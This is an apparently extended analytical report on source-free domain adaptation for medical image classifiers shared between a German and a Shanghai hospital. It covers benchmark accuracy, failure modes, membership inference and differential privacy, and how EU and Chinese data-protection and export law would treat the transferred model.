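| No adaptation | 2020 | source model | 60.2 | 46.6 |
| Best conventional method in the comparison | 2019 | source data | 67.6 | 76.4 |
| SHOT | 2020 | source model | 71.8 | 82.9 |
| UCon-SFDA | 2025 | source model | 73.6 | 89.6 |
| ME-SFDA | 2026 | source model | 74.0 | 89.6 |
| Feature Universe | 2026 | source model | 74.4 | 87.7 |
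| CLIP, no adaptation | 2021 | CLIP | 76.3 | 85.3 |
| DUET | 2025 | source model and CLIP | 84.7 | 91.4 |
| VSFOT | 2026 | source model and CLIP | 85.3 | 90.6 |
| ProS2T | 2026 | CLIP | 85.4 | 91.1 |

SHOT beat the conventional methods on both benchmarks without using any source data during adaptation, but the comparison slightly favors SHOT. Liang and colleagues copied the conventional results from earlier papers, and their source model scored 60.2% on Office-Home before adaptation, against 46.1% for one trained in the older way. Some of SHOT's lead may therefore come from a better starting point. On a smaller benchmark called Office, the best conventional method was slightly ahead, at 89.3% to 88.6%.

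Progress without CLIP has since been slow on Office-Home, where the 2025 and 2026 methods in the table are only two or three points ahead of SHOT. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Source-Free Domain Adaptation*, report a similar relative gain over SHOT of 3.2% on Office-Home, and 7.5% on VisDA. Tang and colleagues list UCon-SFDA at 80.3% on Office-Home, but Zhou and colleagues list it at 73.6%. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because Tang and colleagues themselves describe another method, at 73.6%, as the previous best. Zhou and colleagues also list CADTrans, a 2025 method without CLIP, at 82.9%, far above its rivals. A stronger underlying network may explain part of its lead.

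Without any adaptation, and without using Office-Home's source images, CLIP is already more accurate on that dataset than SHOT and the three newer methods that rely on the source model alone. Zhou and colleagues noticed that the choice of source model hardly matters once CLIP guides the adaptation. When SHOT adapts to the "artistic" images of Office-Home, its accuracy is 68.0%, 67.9% or 74.2%, depending on which of the other three styles the source model was trained on. VSFOT, which is guided by CLIP, reaches 83.0%, 83.5% and 83.7% in the same three cases.

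They therefore dropped the source model altogether and trained a randomly initialised network on the target images, with CLIP as its guide. The training labels come from a sum of the two models' standardised scores:

z = N(z_CLIP) + λ(t) N(z_new), with λ(t) = min(1, (t/T)³)

N puts both sets of scores on the same scale, t is the time since training began, and T is the time after which both models count equally. The new network has almost no influence on its own labels while it is untrained, and gains influence as it learns. It eventually performs about as well as the best methods that use a source model.

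If this worked for chest scans, hospital B would need neither hospital A's data nor its model, and the legal questions about exchanging them would disappear. But Office-Home and VisDA contain everyday objects, such as staplers and trucks, and the web has plenty of captioned images of these. CLIP's success on them is weak evidence that it would work for tuberculosis, and even weaker evidence that it would work for vibrations in a bearing. For specialised data, the rows without CLIP are the better guide.

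In the recent results, Zhou and colleagues and Tang and colleagues compare only source-free methods and CLIP, and include no conventional method. A conventional method using the latest networks or CLIP might do better than the 2019 figures suggest. The table supports the claim that source-free adaptation works on these benchmarks, but it doesn't show how much accuracy an adapter loses today by not having the source data.

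### Putting the source data back

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) compared conventional and source-free adaptation directly in *Unveiling the Superior Paradigm*. They ran what they call classical methods of both kinds on five image collections and concluded that source-free adaptation is generally better. One test adapted models from three styles to a fourth in DomainNet, a large and difficult collection of pictures in very different styles. The unadapted model averaged 41.9%, the best conventional method 54.6% and a version of SHOT, a source-free method, 58.7%. One conventional method scored 38.5%, worse than no adaptation.

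Source-free methods also converged after about 200 training steps, whereas conventional ones needed between 1,000 and 5,000. This shortens training for hospital B, though partly because hospital A has already trained the model on the source data. A model also takes up less storage than its data, by a factor of about 40 in Liang and colleagues' file sizes. Wang, Han and colleagues cite those sizes but overstate the difference as at least "40 orders of magnitude".

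Their most useful experiment for the third premise adds labelled source data to the loss used by source-free methods. When the source and target images were fairly similar, as in Office-Home, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. When they were very different, the source data reduced accuracy. Adding Quickdraw, a set of crude doodles, reduced accuracy on other styles by up to 30%, and standard techniques for aligning the two sets did not fully prevent the drop. Researchers call this negative transfer, in which fitting data unlike the target images makes the model worse at classifying them.

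Scans from two hospitals look much more alike than doodles and photographs do. If the result for similar images also held for scans, the GDPR's minimisation principle would count against reusing the German scans. However, that result comes from images of household objects, and a difference of one point might matter to a radiologist.

The experiment by Wang, Han and colleagues shows only that the methods they tried use source data badly. Having the data cannot make the best available result worse, because an adapter can always ignore them. The researchers found a better use for source data in a setting where some source holders share data and others share only models. Instead of adding the shared data to the loss, they tested each source model on them and gave the more accurate models more weight. This produced small gains on DomainNet, raising the accuracy of the version of SHOT from 58.7%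 to 59.3% and that of another source-free method from 58.5% to 59.4%.

### When pseudo-labels are wrong

Pseudo-labels can reinforce mistakes. If the classifier takes many trucks for buses, their features pull the "bus" centre towards trucks, so more trucks are labelled as buses and the model is then trained on those wrong labels. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Confusion Loop*, point out that such confusion often runs in one direction, with trucks mistaken for buses but rarely the reverse. It also changes during training. Most methods miss both patterns because they treat the similarity between two classes as mutual and fixed.

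More fundamentally, SHOT and similar methods assume that each class forms its own cluster of features, but the clusters overlap when classes differ only in fine details. An active tuberculosis infection and the scar of an old one can look alike on an X-ray, and the arrangement of unlabelled scans may not reveal the boundary between them. Wang, Feng and colleagues look for confusable pairs in the model's predictions and give CLIP phrases such as "a truck that looks like a bus". This remedy again depends on a vision-language model that covers the subject.

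Averages can hide such errors. On VisDA, SHOT raised overall accuracy from 46.6% to 82.9% and accuracy on trucks from 8.0% to 58.2%, but accuracy on cars fell from 67.6% to 57.3%. Tang and colleagues report a larger drop, from 96.3% to 12.3% on knives, when they tried to improve a method called TPDS by replacing its feature extractor with CLIP's. If one of those classes were a rare but dangerous disease, the average would be a poor guide to whether the model was safe to use.

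### When classes are unbalanced

L_div favours answers spread evenly over the classes, which is reasonable for a benchmark with similar numbers of each object, but patients are not usually divided so evenly. Suppose three of hospital B's four scans are healthy and one is diseased, and the model gets all of them right with 95% confidence. The average probability of "healthy" is then 0.725, and the difference in the earlier table comes to 0.39. A model that wrongly called one of the healthy patients diseased would reach 0.49, so the loss is better for the wrong answer. In a screening programme where only one person in a hundred is ill, an even split would be far from the truth.

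The harm depends on the method. Liang, Sheng and colleagues tested a version of Office-Home in which classes common in the source data are rare in the target data, and vice versa. Their method raised accuracy from 53.0% to 61.1%, a gain of about 8 points, compared with 12 on ordinary Office-Home. A black-box version of SHOT, with the same diversity term, reached 60.7%. An earlier black-box method, DINE, hardly improved accuracy on average, and on two of the six tasks it did worse than no adaptation, in one case lowering accuracy from 37.1% to 27.5%.

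Liang, Sheng and colleagues reduce the problem by estimating how common each class is from the model's current predictions and correcting for it during training. Because the estimate comes from the same model that makes the mistakes, it can also be wrong. Hospital B could instead use outside information, such as local disease rates, though patients who come for a chest scan are not a random sample of the city's population.

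Unbalanced classes also cause problems for methods that do have the source data. *Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation* (2024) reports that the accuracy of every conventional method tested fell as the largest class grew relative to the smallest. Sending the German scans to Shanghai would therefore not remove the difficulty, though hospital B would at least learn how common the disease was among hospital A's patients.

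### When the shift is large

Source-free adaptation starts from the source model's predictions, so some of these must be correct for it to work. Liang, Sheng and colleagues include an extreme case from DomainNet, in which a model trained on doodles has to recognise photographs of 345 kinds of object. Adaptation raised its accuracy nearly fivefold, from 3.6% to 17.4%, which is still too low for most purposes.

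Artificial tasks like this may exaggerate the problem, but *In Search for a Generalizable Method for Source Free Domain Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Denton and colleagues, 2023) reports failures under a naturally occurring shift. The source model identified bird species from recordings made by pointing a microphone at a particular bird. The researchers adapted it to recordings from microphones left running outdoors, where several birds sing at once over wind and rain, and where each place has only some of the species. Several methods that do well on images, including SHOT, did not consistently improve the model, and some made it worse.

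Boudiaf and colleagues attribute part of the trouble to the model's low confidence. Under a severe shift, the model was unsure of nearly everything, and methods that reduce entropy then make it more confident in guesses that are little better than chance. Most methods also assume that each input has exactly one label, but a bird recording may contain several species or none, and a chest scan can show two diseases at once. Their method trains the model to predict its earlier labels while random parts of the network are switched off, and encourages recordings with similar features to take similar labels. It improved the model steadily on the bird recordings and also did well on pictures.

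### Why failure is hard to notice

One of the methods in the bird study used the same switching-off technique without comparing similar recordings. It improved the model everywhere, but only if training stopped at the right moment, because accuracy declined after that. Boudiaf and colleagues could find that moment because they had labels for the new recordings, which someone who really needs source-free adaptation does not have.

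Hospital B can track progress only through the loss, which can improve while accuracy falls. The loss goes down as the model grows more confident, even if its diagnoses are wrong, and doesn't change if two classes are swapped. Choosing settings such as the weight β is just as difficult. Researchers running a benchmark can pick the value that gives the best accuracy on the target images, but Hospital B can't measure that accuracy. To avoid tuning on target accuracy, Boudiaf and colleagues chose settings on separate labelled datasets, one for sound and one for pictures, and then kept them fixed. Hospital B could do something similar with public chest scans from a third hospital, if their shift from the original training data resembled its own.

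Testing a model on scans it did not adapt to is a sensible check for memorisation. Wang, Han and colleagues set aside a tenth of the target images and found nearly the same accuracy on them as on the rest, so the models had not merely memorised their training images. This check also required labels. Zhu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error on target data and show how it is affected by three properties they call representativeness, generalization and variety. The bound can guide the design of a method, but it does not replace counting the cases a hospital misses.

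Hospital B needs some labelled scans of its own to test the adapted classifier, even if it does not train on them. If its radiologists label 200 randomly chosen scans and the classifier classifies 80% of them correctly, its true accuracy is probably within about 5.5 percentage points of that figure. But if one patient in fifty has the disease, the 200 scans will include only about four sick people, too few to judge how well the classifier finds them. Hospital B would do better to collect scans from patients whose diagnosis a laboratory test has confirmed, along with scans from a sample of healthy patients. That takes perhaps a few weeks, and conventional adaptation would require it too, because labels from Germany can't be used to measure the classifier's accuracy in Shanghai.

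## Whether a trained model still holds regulated data

Suppose hospital B can adapt the classifier well enough without the German scans. Hospital A then sends Shanghai a file containing the classifier's several million parameters and no scans. The fourth premise is that this spares hospital A the legal burden of sending the scans. That premise fails if someone can use the file to learn something about a particular patient.

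### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

In September 2024 the Irish data-protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. That December, the EDPB answered in Opinion 28/2024 that it does not. Some models, such as a speech generator fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, can never be anonymous because their purpose is to give out information about people in the training data. Hospital A's classifier is instead meant to diagnose new patients, but the EDPB warns that personal data can still remain "absorbed" in such a model's parameters, in a mathematical form from which someone may be able to recover it.

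A model of this kind is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person whose data went into the training:

- Someone extracts personal data about that person directly from the model, including by statistical inference.
- Someone obtains such data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident.

The assessment covers any means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. In ordinary source-free adaptation, hospital B receives the parameters, so it could try either route. In black-box adaptation, it could only send queries, but the EDPB also wants developers to consider what would happen if the model leaked.

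The test is demanding because it covers "every person". A classifier trained on 50,000 scans fails if it reveals the data of even one patient, such as one whose unusual ribs it has memorised. The EDPB tells authorities to expect that a model will probably need a thorough evaluation before anyone can call it anonymous. Hospital A has to supply the evidence, and if it is insufficient, the authority may conclude that the hospital has breached its duty under Article 5(2) of the GDPR to demonstrate compliance.

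The EDPB lists the kinds of evidence that count. Some of it concerns design, including how the developer chose its sources, whether it coded or filtered the data, and whether its training method limited overfitting, in which a model learns details of individual examples along with the general pattern. Audits and code reviews can confirm that the developer kept to its plan. The developer should also test the model against known attacks and record who ran the tests, how, and with what results. The list also includes the ratio of training data to parameters. Image classifiers often have millions of parameters and hospital archives only thousands of scans, so hospital A would have to justify its low ratio.

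No single item decides whether a model still holds regulated data, and resistance to known attacks does not show that a model will resist new ones. The EDPB also allows the level of testing to vary with access. A model that anyone can download needs to resist more attacks than a model that only a hospital's staff can use. Hospital A's classifier falls between the two because it goes to one known recipient abroad.

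### Anonymous for whom

Under the opinion, authorities should also apply the latest general guidance on anonymisation. In 2024 that was an opinion from 2014, and the EDPB published draft guidelines updating it in July 2026. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) describes the draft as cautious but more structured and practical than the 2014 opinion.

The draft follows the relative approach of *EDPS v SRB*, which could help hospital A. Hospital A has the original scans and the patients' names, while hospital B has neither, so the same file might be personal data for hospital A in Germany and anonymous for hospital B in Shanghai.

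Other parts of the draft make that result harder to reach. A trained model is a kind of aggregate data, and aggregate data can relate to individuals if a technique exists that reveals facts about them. A recipient's means include people it can hire, so the classifier isn't anonymous just because hospital B's radiologists don't know how to attack neural networks. The EDPB also expects the risk of identification to grow as techniques improve, so data that were once anonymous can become personal again. Hospital A can retest its own copy of the classifier every year, but it cannot easily retrieve the copy in Shanghai if a test fails.

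### The contrary view from Hamburg

Hamburg's data-protection authority, the HmbBfDI, took nearly the opposite position on language models five months before the EDPB's opinion. In its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), it argues that such models store no personal data, so merely keeping one on a server is not processing under the GDPR. The GDPR still applies to training with personal data and to a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

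Language models split text into tokens, fragments that are usually shorter than a word, and learn how likely one token is to follow another. The HmbBfDI's paper uses the name Mia Müller as an example. The model contains the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and parameters that make "ller" a likely continuation of "Mü" in some contexts, but no entry for her. In the Court of Justice's cases, personal data included IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, whose function is to point to a particular person or thing. The HmbBfDI argues that fragments and the statistical relations between them have no such function.

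The paper acknowledges that researchers have made language models reproduce training text. It argues that this usually takes a targeted attack, and that the attacker needs the original training data to tell memorized text from invented text. Such an attack might therefore require disproportionate effort or be illegal in Germany, and the Court does not count either kind of means for identifying a person. The paper also cites guidance from the Danish authority, which compares a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregate conclusions.

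The argument about tokens doesn't apply to a chest-scan classifier, which has no tokens. The Danish comparison fits it much better. A model that sorts scans into "healthy" and "diseased" looks like a summary of many patients, and this is probably hospital A's best argument. The argument about effort is weaker here than for a chatbot, because a chatbot's ordinary users have neither the parameters nor the training data, while hospital B has the parameters, technical staff and no time limit.

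The EDPB has also rejected the more general idea behind the Hamburg paper, taking the view that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. Data-protection authorities are supposed to take "utmost account" of the EDPB's opinion, so hospital A would be unwise to rely on a discussion paper that preceded it. Germany's federal data-protection commissioner, the BfDI, also takes a different position from Hamburg. The BfDI (2025) wrote, when announcing a consultation on AI models in July 2025, that these models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

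### Membership inference and model inversion

Membership inference is one of the two kinds of attack that matter most for a classifier. The attacker already has a record, such as a patient's scan, and wants to know whether it was in the training set. The attack exploits overfitting. A classifier might give a scan it was trained on a probability of 0.99 for the correct class, and a similar new scan only 0.85. The attacker trains a substitute, called a shadow model, on their own data, so they know which examples were used to train it. They record how its outputs differ between those examples and new ones, then look for the same difference in the outputs of the model under attack.

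A membership inference attack indicates whether a person's record was in the training set, and the importance of that fact depends on whose records the set contains. If hospital A trained on everyone who came for a chest scan, the attacker learns that the patient once visited hospital A. If it trained only on tuberculosis patients, the attacker learns a diagnosis. In Hamburg's view, a successful attack shows only that a record was probably used in training, not that the model stores it. The EDPB's test is whether someone can obtain personal data, regardless of whether the model stores it, and its opinion says membership inference may be possible in realistic scenarios.

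Model inversion uses a classifier to generate an image of a chosen class. The attacker starts with random noise and changes it step by step to raise the probability of that class, until the model is almost certain. If each class is one person, as in face recognition, the image can resemble that person's face. Hospital A's classes each contain thousands of patients, so inversion is more likely to produce a blurred image of a diseased lung that matches no one patient. The risk is greater for a rare disease, because the image for a class with only three patients may look very much like one of them.

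### Methods that regenerate the source data

Some source-free methods replace the missing source data with generated images or features, which is much like deliberately inverting the model. Liang, Sheng and colleagues warn that sharing a model's parameters creates a risk of inversion, particularly with methods that estimate the source distribution this way.

These methods weaken the privacy case for all source-free adaptation, because hospital B receives the same file whether it adapts the classifier with SHOT or with an image generator. If a generator can recover useful stand-ins for the German scans, the file already contained that information. The approach's two aims also conflict, since the more closely the generated images resemble the source data, the less hospital A gains by not sharing the originals.

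However, an artificial scan can help hospital B without matching any one German patient, if it shows what disease generally looks like on a German scanner. Yang, Ma and Yuen (2022) try to generate such images in *Revealing Task-Relevant Model Memorization for Source-Protected Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They train a generator using only the source model's answers, not its parameters. During training, a score rewards images that transfer well to the new setting and contain little sensitive detail. This makes the generator less likely to reproduce details that the model memorised by accident, but this protection depends on how well the score recognises them.

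### Attacks on models that are passed on and models that stay

*Domain Adaptation without Model Transferring* (Wu, Shi et al., 2021) measured how much a source model reveals about its training data. It also proposed a stricter alternative, in which the source data and source model stay with their holder and the party doing the adaptation keeps its own data too.

In the two-hospital case, hospital A would run its classifier on a third, unrelated set of images and send hospital B only the predicted labels. Hospital B would train a new model on these images and labels, then fine-tune it on its own scans with pseudo-labels. It would then alter the unrelated images so their features resembled those of its scans, ask hospital A to label them again, and repeat the training. In the experiments, the unrelated images were 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection.

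Wu, Shi and colleagues ran the attack on DomainNet. They used the source model for one style as the shadow model and trained a small network to tell that model's training images from other images by the probabilities the model gave them. They then used this network on the source models for other styles and on new models trained only on labelled ImageNet photographs. The table shows how often the attack correctly identified whether an image had been in the source model's training set.

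| Style of the source images | Source model | New model trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 91.0% | 52.2% |
| Infographics | 82.5% | 71.3% |
| Paintings | 92.9% | 69.9% |
| Doodles | 99.2% | 56.9% |
| Photographs | 97.4% | 89.4% |
| Sketches | 92.1% | 51.6% |

The average falls from 92.5% to 65.2%, which is good evidence that a source model's answers contain traces of its training images. The individual figures are harder to interpret, because a score of 50% amounts to guessing only if half the images were in the training set. Wu, Shi and colleagues ran the attack on the entire dataset, and if most of its images were training images, always answering "yes" would score above 50%.

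The 89.4% for photographs is also odd, because that new model had seen neither the source images nor the source parameters and so can hardly have memorised the images. ImageNet also consists of photographs, so the new model may have been confident about photographs in general, and the attack may have counted this confidence as memorisation. If so, the same effect may explain part of the attack's success against the source models.

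Keeping the model with its owner reduced accuracy. On Office-Home the method reached 66.3%, compared with 71.2% for SHOT and 59.8% without adaptation. On DomainNet it reached only 35.7%, below both SHOT (44.2%) and the unadapted source models (44.0%).

### Knowledge of classes that the adapter never had

Devalapally, Jain and colleagues (2026) looked for a different kind of leak. Suppose hospital A's classifier also recognises a disease that none of hospital B's patients has. They asked whether the classifier can still recognise that disease after hospital B adapts it to its own scans.

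They tested this on benchmarks by leaving some classes out of the target data, adapting the source model, and then measuring its accuracy on target-style images of the missing classes. They compared SHOT with SF(DA)², a 2024 method that groups target images with similar features, and with their own method, which makes the model forget the missing classes during adaptation. The first figure in the table is accuracy on the missing classes, and the figure in brackets is accuracy on the others.

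| Images | SF(DA)² | SHOT | Forgetting during adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 58.1% (75.8%) | 24.7% (73.7%) | 0.0% (75.1%) |
| Office-31 | 90.1% (76.8%) | 68.0% (76.0%) | 0.0% (76.6%) |
| DomainNet, 126 classes | 38.7% (67.7%) | 39.6% (67.8%) | 0.0% (65.6%) |
| Chest X-rays | 16.0% (36.9%) | 20.2% (31.1%) | 0.0% (38.1%) |

A model retrained from scratch without the missing classes scores 0% on them, so any accuracy above that came from the source data. SHOT's results are easy to explain because it freezes the classifier h and passes on whatever h contains. The X-ray test moved a model from CheXpert, a public collection, to another public collection from the US National Institutes of Health. This test is closest to the case of the two hospitals, but it is also the weakest evidence because accuracy was low throughout and the SF(DA)² figure of 16.0% varied by about nine points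 between runs.

Devalapally and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack on whole classes, which tests whether a model behaves as if it was trained on a missing class. On DomainNet, the attack was right 64.5% of the time for SF(DA)² and 65.5% for SHOT. It was right 53.1% of the time for the retrained model, which was trained without those classes, so the leak is about 12 points above that baseline.

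They describe removing such traces as essential for complying with the GDPR. This goes too far for most classes, because knowing what a fork or a collapsed lung looks like reveals nothing about an identifiable person. The GDPR becomes relevant if a class represents one person, or is so small that it effectively does. State secrecy is a separate concern, and one of their examples is a land-use model that has learned to recognise army areas and airports and is then transferred to another country.

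Their remedy combines inversion with retraining. It generates an image that the model assigns to the unwanted class, then teaches the model to give another answer:

ŷ_k = 0 for the unwanted class, and ŷ_k = y_k / (1 − y_u) for every other class k

Here y_k is the probability the model gives class k, and y_u is the probability it gives the unwanted class. If the unwanted class is fork and the model rates an image 90% fork, 6% spoon and 4% knife, the new target is 0% fork, 60% spoon and 40% knife. Training alternates between this step and ordinary adaptation.

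The remedy works only during adaptation, when hospital B already has the complete source model, so hospital A would have to trust hospital B to remove the unwanted classes. When Devalapally and colleagues applied it to the Office-Home model before adaptation, as hospital A would have to if it removed the classes itself, the adapted model still recognised 52.0% of images from those classes. When they applied it after adaptation, it removed the classes but reduced accuracy on the others from about 75% to 58.2%.

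### Differential privacy and its price

Hospital A can reduce the risk before it sends anything by training with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the finished model. The EDPB names it as an example of the techniques that authorities should look for. *Membership Inference Attacks on Deep Regression Models for Neuroimaging*, a 2021 paper on brain scans, gives the usual formulation, in which training on two datasets that differ in a single record must produce similar models. In plain notation:

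Pr[training on D gives a model in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in R] + δ

D and D′ are the two datasets, and R is any set of possible models. Epsilon (ε) sets how far the two probabilities may differ, and a smaller value means more privacy. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails.

The formula also limits membership inference. If half the scans an attacker examines were in the training set, and δ is small enough to ignore, no attack can have an accuracy above e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

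| ε | e^ε | Highest possible accuracy of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% |
| 4 | 55 | 98.2% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

At ε = 10, differential privacy guarantees almost no protection, though real attacks may succeed far less often than the guarantee allows. *DIME* (2026) tested five attacks on image generators trained on 1,000 photographs of celebrities, and all five fell to nearly chance level at ε = 1, 4 and 10. One was a new attack that beat its strongest rival by 8 to 15 points on ordinary models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Deep Regression Models for Neuroimaging* (2021) likewise found that differential privacy could make realistic attacks on brain-scan models less successful even when the formal guarantee was meaningless. Under the EDPB's opinion, results like these count as evidence that a model resists the attacks tested. Only a small ε also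 protects against attacks not yet invented, and the opinion does not say how small it must be.

*Generalization Techniques Empirically Outperform Differential Privacy against Membership Inference* (2021) explains DP-SGD, the usual method for training a model with differential privacy. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, a list of small changes to the parameters that would improve the model's answer for that example. DP-SGD shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length C, averages the gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and then updates the model. Shortening the gradients limits how much an unusual scan can influence the model, and the noise hides the remaining influence.

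The protection applies to each record rather than each patient. *DIME* puts all the photographs of any one celebrity on the same side of its test because DP-SGD does not address links between pictures of the same person. Many of hospital A's patients will have several scans, and an ε of 1 per scan becomes roughly 5 for a patient with five scans. The hospital should therefore limit the length of each patient's combined gradient, not each scan's.

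The noise also makes models less accurate. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, reports that private classifiers withstood strong attackers only when they performed their task poorly, and that private training took about ten times as long. *Assessing the impact of differential privacy in transfer learning* found that private training widened the differences in accuracy between groups of people and between domains. This is a problem for source-free adaptation, which starts with a gap between domains. The title of *Generalization Techniques Empirically Outperform Differential Privacy against Membership Inference* points to ordinary measures against overfitting as a less demanding option. These may work well against known attacks, but they don't guarantee privacy.

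A master's thesis from Aalto University, *Differentially private source-free domain adaptation*, applies these ideas to SHOT. It shows that membership inference works against source-free adaptation, then trains with DP-SGD on both the source and target data, so that the finished model protects patients at both hospitals. *Differentially Private Domain Adaptation with Theoretical Guarantees* (Bassily, Cortes and colleagues, 2024) assumes a public source dataset and protects only the target data, so it would not help hospital A.

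Adding noise isn't enough to make SHOT private, because DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for each scan, while SHOT's diversity term, L_div, depends on the average prediction over many scans, and its class centres also combine many patients. The thesis changes the architecture, and one variant uses a few labelled examples to make the pseudo-labels more reliable. Privacy probably reduces accuracy most through the pseudo-labels. Noise makes hospital A's classifier less accurate, so hospital B computes its pseudo-labels from worse predictions, and if hospital B adds noise of its own, it has less chance of correcting them. The loss of accuracy depends on ε, the number of scans and the difference between the scanners, so hospital A would have to measure it on real scans before relying on the method.

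If hospital A trains its classifier in the ordinary way, it cannot assume that the model file is anonymous. A classifier with two large classes, little overfitting and good resistance to known attacks has a reasonable chance of passing the EDPB's test. A face-recognition model, or a classifier for a disease that only a handful of patients have, is much less likely to pass.

### Model weights in Chinese law

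Article 3 of the DSL defines data as any record of information and does not mention models. A model's weights record what training extracted from the data, so on a literal reading the DSL covers them. This would change little for most models, since the law lets ordinary data leave China without a special procedure.

Whether the weights count as important data would matter more. The 2021 car rules list street video with faces or number plates as important data, but they do not mention models trained on such video. A carmaker in Shanghai could therefore argue that it needs permission to export the video but not the driving model. This argument is reasonable but risky, because the list ends with a general category for other data that could endanger national security or the public interest. That category might well include a model that had learned to recognise military sites.

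If hospital B had trained the classifier on its own patients, the PIPL would matter too. Read literally, its definition of anonymised information would be harder for a model to meet than the EDPB's test, because the definition does not exclude unlikely or expensive attacks. Neither the PIPL nor the DSL specifies how to treat a model.

Export controls treat model weights as technology. Article 25 of the DSL applies them to data that are controlled items, and the Export Control Law of 2020 includes technical documents and other data related to such items. China also keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. In 2020 the government added technology for personalised recommendations, a change many observers thought was aimed at a forced sale of TikTok. These restrictions depend on what a model does, not on whose data it was trained on. A recommendation model could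 need an export licence even if it contained no personal data, so source-free adaptation would not remove that requirement.

The State Council's Regulation on Overseas Investment, in force since 1 July 2026, refers to the same controls. Article 13, which China Briefing's *What China’s New ODI Regulation Mean for Multinationals* (2026) quotes in translation, bars investors from exporting prohibited goods, technologies, services or related data "when carrying out outbound investment activities", and requires authorisation for restricted ones. Investors may not get round this by sending technical staff abroad or by giving guidance or training across borders. The quoted text does not mention models or weights, and it relies on existing export rules to determine what is prohibited or restricted.

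China Briefing reads Article 13 more broadly, as a ban on Chinese entities transferring restricted technology and data abroad. It expects Chinese partners in joint ventures, licensing deals and research programmes to ask for compliance reviews and clauses against passing on data, which would slow negotiations, especially in fields such as life sciences. That is plausible for cautious companies, but the article is narrower. If hospital B licensed a classifier to hospital A without investing in Germany, Article 13 would not apply, although the ordinary export controls would. If a Chinese company opened a German subsidiary and sent it a model that used a restricted technology, the company would need authorisation. It would also need authorisation if its engineers travelled to Germany and rebuilt the model there from memory.

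## Legal duties that remain after source-free adaptation

If hospital A can show that its classifier is anonymous, it can send the classifier to Shanghai without meeting the GDPR's transfer rules, but both hospitals still have legal duties before and after the transfer. If the classifier is not anonymous, several duties that applied to the scans also apply to it.

### Duties at each step

Hospital A needs the same legal basis and the same exception for health data to train on its patients' scans, whether it later shares the scans or only the classifier. In either case, it also has to tell patients about the use and delete the training copy on time. The training step is easy to overlook because source-free methods start from an existing model.

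If the classifier still contains patients' data, sending it to an organisation outside the EU discloses health data. Hospital A would then face much the same obstacles as if it had sent the scans, including the German ban on giving reused patient data to third parties.

Hospital B adapts the classifier on its own patients' scans. The PIPL's consent rules apply to this reuse as they would to training, even though the scans are unlabeled. Hospital B also handles personal information whenever it runs the adapted classifier on a new patient's scan, although consent to the diagnosis would normally cover that.

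The GDPR probably does not bind hospital B directly. It covers an organisation with no establishment in the EU only if that organisation targets or monitors people there, according to *Regulations on the protection of personal data*, guidance from the French data-protection authority, CNIL. Hospital B would take on European duties through the standard clauses, or directly if it were in Vienna.

The table compares source-free adaptation in Shanghai with conventional adaptation, in which one hospital sends its scans to the other.

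| Duty | Effect of source-free adaptation | Who has the duty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis and health-data exception for training | Leaves it | Hospital A |
| Telling German patients about the training and deleting the training copy on time | Leaves it | Hospital A |
| Justifying a second use of the German scans | Removes it | Nobody |
| Justifying the disclosure and transfer of the German scans | Removes it if the classifier is anonymous; otherwise the duty applies to the file | Nobody, or hospital A |
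| Protecting a copy of the German scans in Shanghai | Removes it; a classifier that is not anonymous needs protection instead | Nobody, or hospital B |
| Export procedure for the Chinese scans | Removes it, unless hospital B has to submit scans to an interface in Germany | Nobody, or hospital B |
| Consent to adapt the classifier on Chinese scans | Leaves it | Hospital B |
| Legal ground for diagnosing new patients | Leaves it | Hospital B |
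| Proving that the source data were lawful | Moves most of the work to the source holder, since the adapter cannot inspect the data | Hospital A supplies the evidence and hospital B assesses it |
| Answering a German patient's erasure request | Leaves it for the training set; extends it to the classifier if that holds the patient's data | Hospital A, which may have to notify hospital B |

Source-free adaptation removes some of the heaviest duties, including those for sending German scans to China. But it removes the transfer duties only if the classifier is anonymous.

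### Models trained on unlawfully used data

Now suppose hospital A had neither valid consent nor a research law behind its training. The EDPB considers this problem in its 2024 opinion on AI models and distinguishes three scenarios:

- **The developer uses a model that still holds personal data.** Hospital A keeps using its own classifier. The authority decides case by case whether training and use are separate purposes and how far the missing legal basis affects the later use. If the later use relies on legitimate interest, the earlier breach counts in the balancing test.
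- **Another organisation uses a model that still holds personal data.** The authority examines each organisation's processing separately. It considers whether the second one made an appropriate check that the developer had not used personal data unlawfully.
- **The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it.** The GDPR does not apply to the operation of the model, so the earlier breach should not affect it. The GDPR still covers the data of new patients, but the breach should not make that processing unlawful either.

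In all three scenarios the authority can still act against hospital A for the training. It can fine the hospital, restrict the processing or order it to erase the data it used unlawfully. If erasing part of the dataset is impossible, the authority can order the erasure of the whole dataset or of the model, provided this is proportionate. The EDPB notes that retraining may make such an order unnecessary. National law can be stricter, and the EDPB cites an Italian provision under which nobody may use data processed in breach of data-protection rules.

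In the third scenario, if hospital A can prove that the classifier is anonymous, hospital B can use it even though hospital A broke the law in making it. Adapters therefore have a strong reason to want an anonymous model. The EDPB's answer covers only breaches of the rules on lawfulness, not other breaches such as failing to inform patients.

### Checking the origin of unseen data

If hospital B were in Vienna and the classifier held personal data, hospital B would have to assess where the training scans came from, even though it would never see them. The EDPB expects the second organisation to consider the source of the data, including whether it came from a leak, and whether the model results from an infringement, especially one that an authority or court has already found. The assessment should be more detailed when using the model poses a greater risk to the people in the training data.

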